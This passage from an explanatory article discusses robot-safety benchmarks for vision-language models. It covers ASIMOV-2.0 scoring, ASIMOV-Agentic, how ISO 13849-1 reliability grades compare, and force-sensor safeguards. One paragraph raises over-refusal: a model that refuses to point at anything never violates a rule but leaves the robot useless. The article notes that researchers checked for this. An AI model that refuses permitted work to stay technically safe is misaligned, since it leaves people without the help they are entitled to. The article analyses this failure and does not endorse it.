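These scores are not directly comparable with the violation rates from 2025. None of the percentages in the first column corresponds to a whole number of the original 164 pairs, so Google DeepMind may have changed the questions or the scoring, or averaged several runs. Still, two general-purpose models scored above 90% without special training for robots, which suggests that large models have become much better at following a stated limit in a picture.

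However, the limit is easier to follow in a picture than in a kitchen. The objects in generated pictures have no real weight, so the right answer in ASIMOV-2.0 is whatever human raters agree on. Jindal and colleagues kept a picture only if at least 80% of the raters agreed that it contained a forbidden object. This makes the scoring fair but also tends to remove the sealed cartons and opaque bottles whose weight nobody can judge by eye.

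The violation rate also counts only dangerous errors. That is reasonable for a limit that protects people, but it doesn't show how much work the robot would refuse. A model that refuses to point to anything never breaks a rule, but it would make a robot useless. Jindal and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their trained model still pointed accurately in general.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that is closer to how a robot would use such a model. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, which is often the right response to a sealed carton. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that such tests do not certify the whole robot or establish what it may do at a particular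 site.

The remaining errors are also too frequent for a safety function. Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will help robots meet standards such as ISO 13849-1, which grades how reliable a machine's safety functions are. One common grade, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that handled 20 objects an hour and broke its limits 2.1% of the time would do so about every two and a half hours, which is several hundred thousand times too often. The comparison is harsh, because the test pictures are chosen to contain a forbidden object and most violations would hurt nobody.

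The robot can enforce some limits without the model's judgement. A force sensor in the wrist can measure the load as an object leaves the table, and a simple controller can set the object back down if it weighs over 20 kg. By then the object is only a few millimetres up, so dropping it does little damage. A rule against handling liquids is harder to enforce this way, because a litre of milk and a kilogram of flour weigh almost the same.
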